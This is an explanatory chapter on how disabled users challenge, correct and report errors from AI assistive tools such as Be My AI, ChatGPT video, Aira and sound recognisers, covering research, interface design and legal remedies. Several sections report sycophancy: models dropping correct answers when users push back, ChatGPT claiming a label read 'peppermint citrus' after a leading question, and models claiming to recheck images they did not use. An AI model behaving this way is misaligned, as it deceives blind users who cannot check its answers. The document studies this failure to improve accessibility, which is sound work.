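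## Challenging and correcting an answer on the spot

In a supermarket, Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90. The shopper asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?", and the next answer gave the right price. Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026), who describe the exchange in *Say It My Way*, couldn't tell whether the model had checked the price tag again or just agreed with the shopper. If it had just agreed, it would have confirmed $69.99 even if the tag had said $69.90.

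### What a follow-up can add

People can follow up an answer from a chat-based tool in four main ways:

- They can ask for detail, such as "What is the expiration date?", which points the model to a part of the picture that its first answer left out.
- They can ask for a second look, such as "Read the price again", which gives the model another try at the same photo.
- They can supply a fact, such as "The sanitizer has the blue cap", which the model can match against the picture.
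- They can overrule the answer, such as "This is not the extension number", which tells the model only that they disagree.

Asking the model for more detail or a second look can bring out new evidence, if the photo contains it and the model uses the photo when it answers again. Telling the model a fact adds evidence from the user. Overruling the answer adds no evidence from the image and mostly pushes the model to agree with the user.

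The shopper asked for a second look but also supplied an answer. Saying "Read the price one digit at a time" would have requested the same check without giving the model a figure to confirm.

### An apology and a refusal

A teacher dialled a phone extension from Be My AI and reached the school counsellor instead. The teacher typed in the chat that the number was wrong and received an apology. Alharbi and colleagues report that the teacher likes giving this feedback because "as a user I have the power to improve it". But an apology doesn't supply the right extension or show that the tool will do better next time.

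Be My AI kept calling a user's white cane a hiking pole, even after the user corrected it. The user had expected it to accept the correction, like ChatGPT, which "is not gonna argue with you".

Neither the apology nor the repeated answer helps a user who doesn't already know the truth. A model that apologises to anyone who objects would also have apologised if the teacher had misdialled, and one that always repeats itself would have said "hiking pole" again whether or not it was one. The teacher learned the truth from a phone call, and the other user owned the cane.

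An apology may not mean that the answer has changed. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small text-only models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies with a concession but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often respond to false claims with affirmative phrases that obscure the correction. In either case, a screen reader user who stops listening after "You're right" could be left with the wrong answer.

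### How blind users steer a conversation

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied how 11 blind people, four totally blind and seven legally blind, tried to control Be My AI's answers. In a lab session, the researchers taught them five techniques and had them try five tasks, such as finding an exit door. Participants then used the app on their own for ten days, each submitted roughly 25 or more conversations, and discussed them in a final interview. The researchers collected 55 conversations from the lab and 363 from the ten days of independent use.

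| Technique | Example | What participants did with it |
|---|---|---|
| One-word feedback | "Helpful" | Ten tried it in the lab and six in their diaries |
| Setting the level of detail | "Less details" | Six used it in the lab and six in their diaries, mostly to shorten answers |
| Stating a goal | "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?" | Nine tried it in the lab, and eight spoke well of it in the final interview |
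| Giving reasons | "I only care about finding the soup box" | Five tried it in the lab, and few used it afterwards |
| Describing the object | "The sanitizer has the blue cap" | Ten tried it in the lab, but it appeared in only 7% of diary conversations |
| Splitting up a question | Asking which shelf an item is on, then how far along | Nine used it in their diaries, though the researchers hadn't taught it |

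People mostly asked questions, which appeared on average in about three-quarters of each person's diary conversations. Many liked the idea of describing an object but found it hard to do, because they often didn't know what their things looked like. One participant couldn't describe her own keychain. This limits how often a blind user can supply a visual fact, although a smell, a shape or the name of a shop might work instead.

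One-word feedback was easy to give but not very informative. One participant called a description helpful even though it hadn't been enough to find the door, and another asked, "helpful on what?"

Most conversations were short. In 286 of the 363 diary conversations, participants got what they wanted after a median of two rounds. Another 53 failed after a median of three, often because the photo didn't show the necessary information. The remaining 24 lasted a median of 10.5 rounds, with mixed results. People used the most techniques in these long conversations, probably because simpler questions had failed, so this pattern doesn't mean the techniques worked badly.

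Sending more photos was the most clearly useful correction. When the needed information was missing or unreadable, it solved the problem 66% of the time. But it could take a lot of effort. One participant photographed a bottle from many angles and distances, asked the app how to improve the picture, and never got a clear one.

In a typical diary conversation, the user entered 10 words and the app produced 160. The researchers didn't time the conversations, but 160 words would take 48 seconds to hear at 200 words a minute. Some of the app's text was unwanted, because people couldn't ask a question with their first photo and had to start with a general description. Six of the 11 considered this a serious limitation.

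The success figures are participants' own judgments. Some errors were obvious, such as a bag of salad that had supposedly expired in February 2024, but a few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs.

How people checked depended on the task. They confirmed the position of a door or an object with a hand or a cane, compared apps when a description mattered, and wanted a sighted person to check medication. They checked text less often and tended to accept it if it fitted their expectations. One participant asks about a colour a couple of times, especially with blacks, greys and navies, to see whether the answer stays the same.

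One participant used a better check. She told the app that she was about to photograph her hand touching a bottle, and asked whether to move it left, right, up or down. The photo gave the model new evidence, and she could test its directions by reaching for the bottle.

### When the camera stays on

Live video should make correction easier, because the user can turn an object and ask again without taking another photo. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, tested this with six blind people and two with low vision. In two-hour sessions, the participants used ChatGPT's voice and video mode, released in December 2024, for tasks such as sorting spray bottles and finding an umbrella.

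Correcting a problem on the spot sometimes worked well. When glare hid the label on a chocolate bar, ChatGPT asked the user to tilt the bar away from the light and was then able to read the label. The instruction was useful because it changed what the camera could see.

The most worrying exchange involved two spray bottles, both scented with ruby grapefruit. ChatGPT identified them correctly. When the participant asked, "Are you sure it's not peppermint citrus?", ChatGPT replied that the scent was definitely peppermint citrus if the label said so. She then asked what the label said, and ChatGPT wrongly answered peppermint citrus. When she asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, it apologised for misspeaking.

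Her question about the label was a proper request for evidence, but the wrong scent was already in the conversation. She later described the same pattern with signs in a hallway. If she asked whether there were any, ChatGPT tended to respond as if there were.

Asking for more detail can also produce a longer answer with no more evidence behind it. Another participant held up two seasoning bottles and asked for the ingredients printed on them. The sides facing the camera didn't list any, so ChatGPT described what such seasonings usually contain. When the participant, who was blind, asked it to check the label, it gave much the same list and asked whether the participant could read it. It would have been shorter and more useful to say that the ingredients were on another side of the bottle.

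In one case, a follow-up question did reveal that ChatGPT had guessed. It had directed a participant to a lift behind a wooden door, and when she questioned this, it replied that it had assumed the lift was there based on typical building layouts. It may therefore be worth asking "Can you see that, or are you assuming it?", although the answer about the peppermint label shows that a model can also claim to see something that isn't there.

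People using live video couldn't rely on the tool to watch for them. ChatGPT told one participant that it could describe things continuously as he moved the camera, but it went silent when he did. Another had to ask 18 times whether it could see an umbrella. Both examples come from eight people using an early version, so they show possible failures but don't establish how often these happen now.

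### How often models give up a right answer

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Talked Out of the Truth* with questions about clocks, pathology images, maths diagrams and photos of people. They kept only the questions that a model first answered correctly. They then sent a second message pushing a particular wrong answer, either by stating it flatly or by appealing to popular opinion or the user's belief, confidence or authority. The table shows how often the model switched to that answer.

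| Model | After a flat statement | Average of all five approaches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 68% | 44% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 60% | 51% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 40% | 24% |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 58% | 54% |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 31% | 11% |

Four of the five models gave way most to the flat statement. This is a problem in ordinary conversation, because people state their assumptions without meaning to apply pressure. The models gave way most on the pathology images, which came with yes-or-no questions. Blind users ask many questions of this form, such as whether a shirt has a stain.

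The user in this experiment was always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would have had a perfect score. But that model would also reject valid corrections, and would go on calling the white cane a hiking pole after a user pointed out the mistake. Rabby (2026) found this trade-off in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, which tested 13 models on judging the morality of scenes in pictures. When a user disagreed without giving new evidence, models that corrected more of their mistakes also introduced more new ones.

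Lee measured both effects and gives a simple rule for when a challenge helps. If a share $a$ of the answers is right, a challenge fixes a share $c$ of the wrong ones and ruins a share $k$ of the right ones, then accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

If $a$ is the share of challenged answers that were right, $c$ is the share of wrong answers the model fixes when challenged, and $k$ is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones, then challenges improve accuracy on average only when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B fixed 43.2% of its wrong answers and changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, so challenges helped on average if fewer than about 76% of the challenged answers were right.

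The same rates show what would happen if Ben and Carla challenged the labels they doubted. The app had read 90 of the 100 labels correctly.

| Who challenges | Right readings challenged | Wrong readings challenged | Right readings lost | Wrong readings fixed | Right readings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Ben | 27 | 3 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 87.6 |
| Carla | 3 | 9 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 93.5 |
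| Someone who doubts everything | 90 | 10 | 12.2 | 4.3 | 82.1 |

Carla gains because she has good grounds for most of her doubts. Routinely asking "Are you sure?" makes things worse at these rates, but the rates vary a lot. On easier questions, the same model changed only 3.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, and even Ben's random challenges would have helped slightly. None of Lee's questions involved pictures.

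Reply length also mattered. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, the model fixed only 12% of its wrong answers. Blind users often want short answers, so an app would do better to let the model work at length in the background and read out only the result. Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect in a test with short replies.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports a much worse result for a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which gave brief answers to 200 trivia questions. When told only "I think that's wrong", it lost 71 of its 119 right answers and fixed 12 of its 81 wrong ones. Suggesting the right answer fixed 57 of the 81 errors, but suggesting a plausible wrong one made the model lose 77 of the 119 right answers. The dog bed and the spray bottles fit this pattern. In each case the user named an answer and the model adopted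 it, though only one of the answers was right.

### Asking for a second look

A neutral request to look again avoids suggesting an answer, but the model may still rely on what it has already written. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about a picture, then secretly replaced it with a similar one that had a different answer. In one condition, the model's own text continued with a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again". In another, the user asked it to check again.

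The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, got 89% of the replacement pictures right when it saw them on their own. It got only 34% right after promising to check, but 85% when the user asked it to check. Three other models also did better when the user asked, though one recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. For a blind user, a model's statement that it has rechecked a photo is therefore weak evidence that it has, but asking it to recheck can be worthwhile.

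The swap shows whether a model uses the picture at all, but not whether a second look at a blurred label would succeed after the first had failed. *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests a question closer to that, using mistakes that four Qwen models had made on ordinary test questions. The models corrected 21% to 42% of the mistakes with the earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and 46% to 61% without it.

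This suggests starting a new chat with the same photo and asking again without mentioning the first answer. Fan and colleagues also found that just asking the models to look again gave no reliable improvement, which is less encouraging than Shi and colleagues' result. Blocking the models' access to their earlier reasoning worked better. Both studies used mainly maths and exam pictures, so the figures for labels and letters could differ.

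A new chat can't supply knowledge the model lacks. In Tran's study, starting a new chat fixed none of the 81 trivia errors, which involved no picture for the model to re-examine.

### Fixing dictation, captions and suggested phrases

People who dictate know what the text should say, so they can confidently overrule the software, but they have trouble noticing its errors. The sighted listeners in Hong's dictation experiments missed more than half of them by ear. Suppose a blind person dictates a 200-word email and the software gets 10 words wrong. If they spend a minute listening to it once and catch half of the errors, they will still send five.

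A dictation error can be awkward to fix even after the writer notices it. The writer has to find the word, delete it and say it again, and the software may mishear it the same way. Typing or spelling the word avoids repeating the mistake. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees gets out a Bluetooth keyboard to write feedback because typing on the phone's screen takes so long and dictation "is gonna mess something up". An editor for dictated text should let people jump between doubtful words, hear each one spelled out, and choose from the recogniser's alternatives.

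When a caption is wrong, the speaker usually knows what was actually said, but the deaf reader doesn't. A hearing conversation partner could correct the captions on a shared screen, but this is demanding. In Kuhn and colleagues' study, participants could hear the recording and had nothing else to do, yet they removed only about 47% of the errors while it played. A partner who is also talking would probably correct fewer.

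Caption readers can save effort by asking about one important word. If a caption shows "fifty milligrams", asking aloud "Did you say fifty?" is risky because the doctor may hear "fifteen" and say yes. Showing the doctor the caption, or asking for the number digit by digit, avoids the confusion. These checks work because the speaker's answer provides new evidence, as another photo can for a blind user.

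Communication aids let people who have difficulty speaking select words or phrases for a synthetic voice to say. With an AI-based aid, a user might enter "doctor tomorrow" and get several full sentences to choose from. The correct output is whatever the user wants to say, so they can judge each suggestion directly, as long as they can read or hear it.

People who use a communication aid may accept a suggested sentence that is only close to what they mean. Someone who enters 10 words a minute needs a minute to write a 10-word sentence, but only a few seconds to choose "I have to see the doctor tomorrow," even if they meant that they would like to. If changing "have to" means starting again, many people will leave it, especially when someone is waiting for a reply. A count of accepted suggestions would then overstate how often the suggestions matched what users meant. The aid should let users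 change one word, hear the sentence privately before it is spoken aloud, and return to their original words with a single action.

One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, when discussing feedback forms, that some blind people use communication aids instead of typing. Chat-based tools can also exclude these people from challenging an answer. Ready-made requests such as "read again" and "spell it" would save them from composing a message.

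### An interface for each kind of correction

These corrections are informative under different conditions, so a single chat box doesn't suit them all.

| Correction | When it is informative | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|
| New photo or repeated speech | It captures something that was missing | Directions for moving the camera, or a quick way to ask the speaker to repeat a phrase |
| Question about a detail | The detail is in the photo | A way to ask before the first description, and "not visible in this photo" as a possible answer |
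| Second look | The model works from the photo instead of its earlier text | A "read again" button that starts afresh and reports both answers if they differ |
| Fact from the user | The picture can support or contradict it | A reply that separates what the user supplied from what the image shows |
| Overruling | The user knows the truth directly | A way to edit the answer without persuading the model |

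In the dog bed example, a "read again" button would send the model the same photo without its first reading of $699.90 or the shopper's guess. If the second reading were $69.99, the app could show both prices and suggest taking a closer photo. If the second reading were also $699.90, the price could still be wrong, because the model might make the same mistake twice.

Users should be able to overrule an answer without asking the model to reassess it. If an app calls a user's white cane a "hiking pole", the user should be able to correct the name and have the app use the right one for later photos. When Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied Be My AI, it did not keep preferences between sessions, and many participants wanted it to. The app should mark a saved correction as coming from the user, so that nobody later mistakes it for something confirmed from an image.

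## Reporting errors and reaching a person

The teacher who told Be My AI that it had given the wrong phone extension hoped the message would improve the tool, but got only an apology. A report like that can get the user a correct answer right away, change how the tool works for that user, or lead the developer to change the system for everyone.

### Where a report goes

Be My Eyes passes photos sent to Be My AI to OpenAI, whose model writes the descriptions. According to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, the company deletes chats after 30 days unless the user presses "Keep", and anyone with a question about a response can call a sighted volunteer from the chat. The volunteer may supply the right answer, but the company doesn't explain there whether the call also alerts anyone to the model's mistake. Alharbi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Be My Eyes had asked users to "keep telling us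 about your experiences" without making clear where or how.

Feedback has changed the system for everyone at least once. Be My Eyes (2024) credits 19,000 blind beta testers with persuading OpenAI to allow fuller descriptions of people's faces. But that was a policy change, and it took thousands of testers and a company with direct access to OpenAI, so it doesn't show that one person's report of a misread label would have any effect.

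In the same announcement, Be My Eyes promised not to share photos or their AI descriptions with other companies for training, except in tests that users separately agree to. The company thought this material was unlikely to be useful and might reinforce existing bias. A photo with the user's correction would probably be more useful, but the announcement doesn't mention corrections typed into a chat.

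Many users would welcome a promise that the tool won't save or share their photos, because their willingness to use AI for sensitive print depended heavily on this. But developers then don't receive the photos the tool misreads, so they can't learn from them. A button for sending one photo and its correction to the developer would let users decide case by case.

### Corrections that change one user's tool

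A correction can also stay on the user's own device, and the clearest examples are sound recognisers. In *Not There Yet*, Huang, Chhabria and Jain (2023) gave ten deaf and hard-of-hearing people a smartwatch to use for three weeks with SoundWatch, an app that recognises 20 kinds of sound. The participants filled in weekly surveys and gave an interview at the end.

The app's model had correctly identified 84% of recordings from homes, offices and outdoor places. In daily use, all ten participants reported errors. Rustling clothes set off birdsong alerts, and the app reported a smoke alarm to a participant in hospital who was connected to a heart monitor. It also missed some emergency vehicles. Several participants gradually stopped paying attention to the alerts, and one compared them to "the boy that cried wolf".

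SoundWatch had no button for correcting an alert. In the final interviews, the researchers showed participants a mock-up in which users could tap "inaccurate" and then choose one of the model's two next guesses or enter the right sound. Nine of the ten participants liked the idea, and one called this kind of teamwork with the device "very empowering". Alharbi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that giving feedback increased deaf people's sense of agency. That overstates the finding, because nobody had used the button and the researchers didn't measure participants' sense of control.

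One participant expected to give up by the second day if the app needed more than two or three corrections an hour. SoundWatch reported about 113 sounds a day, or about eight an hour over 14 hours. It would exceed that limit if more than about a third of its alerts were wrong.

*AdaptiveSound* (Do, Dang and colleagues, 2023) describes a working system that lets users mark an alert as right or wrong, choose the correct sound if it was wrong, and rate their certainty from 1 to 5. The software learns less from corrections that users are unsure of.

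In a test on recorded sounds, 100 rounds of feedback brought the model's accuracy to 93.8%, compared with 79.2% for SoundWatch's original model. Giving that much feedback takes about ten minutes. However, the corrections in this test came from the recordings' labels, so they were more reliable than a deaf person's corrections would be.

Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people then used the app for three days. They gave feedback on about a quarter of the 264 sounds it recognised each day. They mostly found out what a sound was by looking for its source, and three sometimes asked a hearing roommate. All 12 thought the app improved, but the study couldn't measure its accuracy in their homes.

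Seven of the 12 said that giving feedback repeatedly could become a burden. They were more willing to give it after the researchers explained that a few minutes in each new place would be enough. An app could easily explain this at the start.

In *UbiHearo* (2026), five deaf and hard-of-hearing people used an Android app for 21 days. The app combines sounds with data from the phone's other sensors to give short advice, such as to watch for traffic. Four of the participants taught it a sound from their own lives.

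| Sound | Recognised before corrections | Recognised after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Campus chime | 0 of 22 | 23 of 23 |
| Television at home | 0 of 30 | 25 of 34 |
| Microwave | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Cash register | 0 of 64 | 32 of 36 |

These are large gains, though the counts don't include false alarms, such as announcing the chime when something else was ringing.

The study's satisfaction figures are harder to trust. Participants tapped "dislike" when the advice didn't fit the situation, and the researchers counted every other output as appropriate, which came to 92% of nearly 34,000. But this method would also count errors as appropriate if a deaf user didn't notice them or was too tired or busy to report them. The participant with the highest score, 99.4%, tapped "dislike" only 22 times in three weeks. The app may have worked unusually well for that person, or they may have reported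 errors less readily than the others.

Correcting UbiHearo changes a small add-on for that user and leaves the shared model unchanged. This limits the damage from a mistaken correction, but another student at the same school would have to teach the app the chime again. Ordinary phones have a similar limitation. Goodman (2025) writes in *Spectra* that Android users can add their own sounds and iPhone users can tune the recogniser to particular alarms and appliances. A participant in Huang and colleagues' study suggested recording an unknown sound and sending it to a group of people who could identify it.

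### Who should do the reporting

Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees wanted to give feedback but disagreed about how often an app should ask. One suggested a small pop-up with an option to skip. Another used Seeing AI so often that they said a request after every scan "would drive me crazy". This person didn't mind rating each call with a Be My Eyes volunteer, because ratings might keep volunteers accountable, but didn't know how anyone could do the same for an automated app. If a bug caused the error, the user would keep reporting the same problem.

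That objection suggests that, besides having a short form, a good reporting system should let users find out whether the developer has confirmed a bug they reported and when a fix arrives. Once the developer knows about the bug, the app could stop asking about it.

Reporting also takes effort, especially for people who find typing on a phone slow or who use a communication aid. One interviewee preferred occasional paid interviews or surveys to filling in forms unpaid, saying "pay me well". Aira already offers a promotion to customers who join its Build AI data collection programme.

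Even willing, well-paid users can report only the errors they notice, and participants in Hong and Kacorri's grocery study noticed only about half.

The unreported errors would mostly be ones that sounded plausible. A developer who fixed only reported errors would therefore remove the obvious ones first. Users would hear fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would be harder to catch, and the drop in reports could make the tool look safer than it was.

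Alharbi and colleagues propose audits centred on disabled people, who would help decide what the tools should get right. The audits would collect outputs that need improvement and identify objects the models need to learn, with particular attention to languages and cultural items current tools misread. Companies would explain how they use the data, pay the people who supply it, and report what they changed as a result.

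The model for this is ACCESS SERVER, a project by the artists Ren Loren Britton and Iz Paehr. It pays disabled people for finding access barriers in cultural institutions, passes on their reports anonymously, and provides optional templates for writing them.

Alharbi and colleagues didn't test the idea with AI tools. An audit that only collected problems participants had noticed would miss the same plausible errors as a report button. It should therefore also have someone check a random sample of outputs against the original pages or objects. If 10% of an app's readings were wrong, checking 400 random ones would usually estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. Blind participants should choose the letters, labels and photographs that go into the sample, because an audit of neatly photographed documents would be a poor guide to their daily use.

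### Reaching a person

Reporting an error doesn't help someone who needs to know today what a letter says, so the usual fallback is a sighted person. In *Remote Sighted Assistance App Use and Thoughts About “Sighted” Assistance*, McDonnall reports that most of the blind and low-vision respondents to a 2023 survey used an app for remote sighted help in daily life. One interviewee in Alharbi and colleagues' study looks for sighted help when something is important and they are "twinging that something's not right".

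The main services differ in who answers and what it costs:

- Be My Eyes offers free video calls at any hour with volunteers, of whom it has more than 7 million, speaking 185 languages.
- Companies in the Be My Eyes Service Directory answer video calls about their own products, and Be My Eyes (2026) announced in August that the US phone company Tracfone had joined, with trained specialists taking the calls.
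- Aira's trained interpreters are available around the clock, with one free five-minute call a day and paid plans for longer use.

A call also lets the user take part in the reading. One interviewee said of filling in a form with a sighted reader, "I'm not going to just let that person take over." The helper can ask the user to move the camera, and the user can ask what else is on the page.

Aira users can also have a human interpreter check an AI description without making a call. Pressing the Aira Verify button sends the interpreter the photo, the user's questions and the AI's answers. According to Aira's *In Case You Missed It*, the AI chat and the check are free, but calls started from the chat use paid minutes unless an offer covers them. A forum user quoted in AppleVis' *Access AI from AIRA Explorer* reports that the interpreter sends back either an "OK" or a revised description.

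Asking an Aira interpreter to check the AI's answer is the most direct way to dispute an image description among these services, because the interpreter can see the photo and the user can't. But the interpreter sees only the photo, so if it leaves out the last line of a label, the interpreter can warn the user that something is missing but can't read it. Seeing the AI's answer first might also make an interpreter more likely to agree with it. For a dose or an account number, it would be safer for the interpreter to read the photo before comparing it with the AI's answer. In its announcement, Aira doesn't give an error rate or a typical waiting time, or say whether it uses interpreters' corrections to improve its AI.

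Human help also carries privacy risks. Be My Eyes advises against using its AI for medicines or dosages, or for sensitive personal or financial information, for which it recommends a trusted friend or relative. Volunteers are strangers, and under the policy announced in 2024, Be My Eyes may also share videos of volunteer calls with organisations that train AI, unless the user opts out by email. This sharing excludes calls to companies and to a user's own friends and family group. On sharing for AI training, the policy protected photos sent to the AI better than video calls with volunteers.

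The biggest limit is that users don't use even a free check when a wrong answer sounds plausible. They could always ask a person to check certain things, such as doses and deadlines, whether or not they suspect an error.

### Contesting a decision and contesting a reading

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that an algorithmic decision about them be revoked. It distinguishes this from recourse, which helps the person get a better decision next time, and from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all.

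Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a more formal account. Their main example is a loan. Let $y$ be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The bank can't observe $y$, so it approves the loan when the estimated chance of repayment is high enough:

$$\hat d = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau$$

The bank holds information $\tilde x$ about the applicant, the model produces the estimate $\hat p$, and the bank's threshold is $\tau$. The decision $\hat d$ is wrong in the strongest sense if it differs from $y$, and in a weaker sense if it differs from the decision that the applicant's true details and the true probability would support.

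The same formula can apply when a blind shopper asks an app whether a soup is free of nuts. Here $y$ is 1 if the label lists no nuts, $\tilde x$ is the photo, and the app answers "no nuts" when its estimate exceeds $\tau$. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision, and each has a counterpart in this example.

| Evidence | Loan | Soup |
|---|---|---|
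| Incorrect information | The bank has the wrong income | The photo cuts off part of the ingredients |
| Conflicting models | An equally good model would approve the loan | An equally good model finds nuts on the label |
| Overlooked evidence | The bank ignored a fact that changes the case | The manufacturer's allergy list includes nuts |

Any of these would be a good reason to withdraw "no nuts". Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that standard explanations, including LIME and counterfactuals, can show only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases, which isn't enough to overturn the decision being contested. That fits the example of the can of tomatoes, where learning that the model relied on the logo didn't show what was in the can.

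Other parts of the theory fit less well. A bank sets its threshold according to the risk it will accept, but with an app, the shopper bears the risk. Someone with a severe nut allergy might want the app to answer only when it is almost certain, while someone who dislikes nuts could accept more errors. Users should therefore have some control over the threshold $\tau$, at least for safety questions.

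Withdrawing an answer also doesn't give the user a correct one. A loan applicant who successfully contests a refusal gets the loan, but a shopper whose app withdraws "no nuts" still doesn't know what is in the soup. The app's answer is easier to check than a lending decision, though, because a sighted person can read the label, while nobody can be sure in advance that an applicant will repay.

The most serious mismatch is that Huang and Grote leave it to the person challenging a decision to find the error, but a blind user often has little to go on besides the app's answer. Their account of justification suits this situation better because it makes developers and the organisations using a model responsible for showing that it is reliable. Audits also fit this approach because they test the whole tool. Huang and Grote think ordinary people lack the technical expertise to evaluate a model's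 reliability. That is a fair point about statistics, but blind users know better than most engineers which photos and documents the test should include.

### Legal routes after a harmful error

The law makes the same distinction between decisions and readings. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to human intervention and to contest automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to some of the evidence they describe, but Article 22 would not normally cover reading a soup label aloud. The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act also concerns decisions about people.

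These rights could matter if an organisation acted on a misreading. For example, if a tax authority automatically penalised someone over a misread figure, they could challenge the penalty because it rested on incorrect information. The challenge wouldn't oblige the toolmaker to correct the reading or pay the penalty.

Product liability law is more relevant to a misread medicine label. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software and, as adopted, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a wrong dose could seek compensation from the software's maker but would generally have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A single wrong answer might not be enough to show a defect. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it probably wouldn't help someone who only lost money by missing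 a deadline.

Disability law mainly places duties on the organisations that disabled people deal with. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires public bodies and many businesses to communicate effectively with disabled people. A deaf patient could therefore complain about a hospital that relied on unusable automatic captions, but this duty does not apply to the developer of the captioning software.

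In any of these disputes, the user would need evidence of the tool's output. Be My AI's 30-day deletion rule makes that difficult for someone who discovers an error months later. A user who has acted on an important reading should press "Keep" and hold on to the original letter or package. A maker could also point out that it had warned users not to rely on the tool for medicines.
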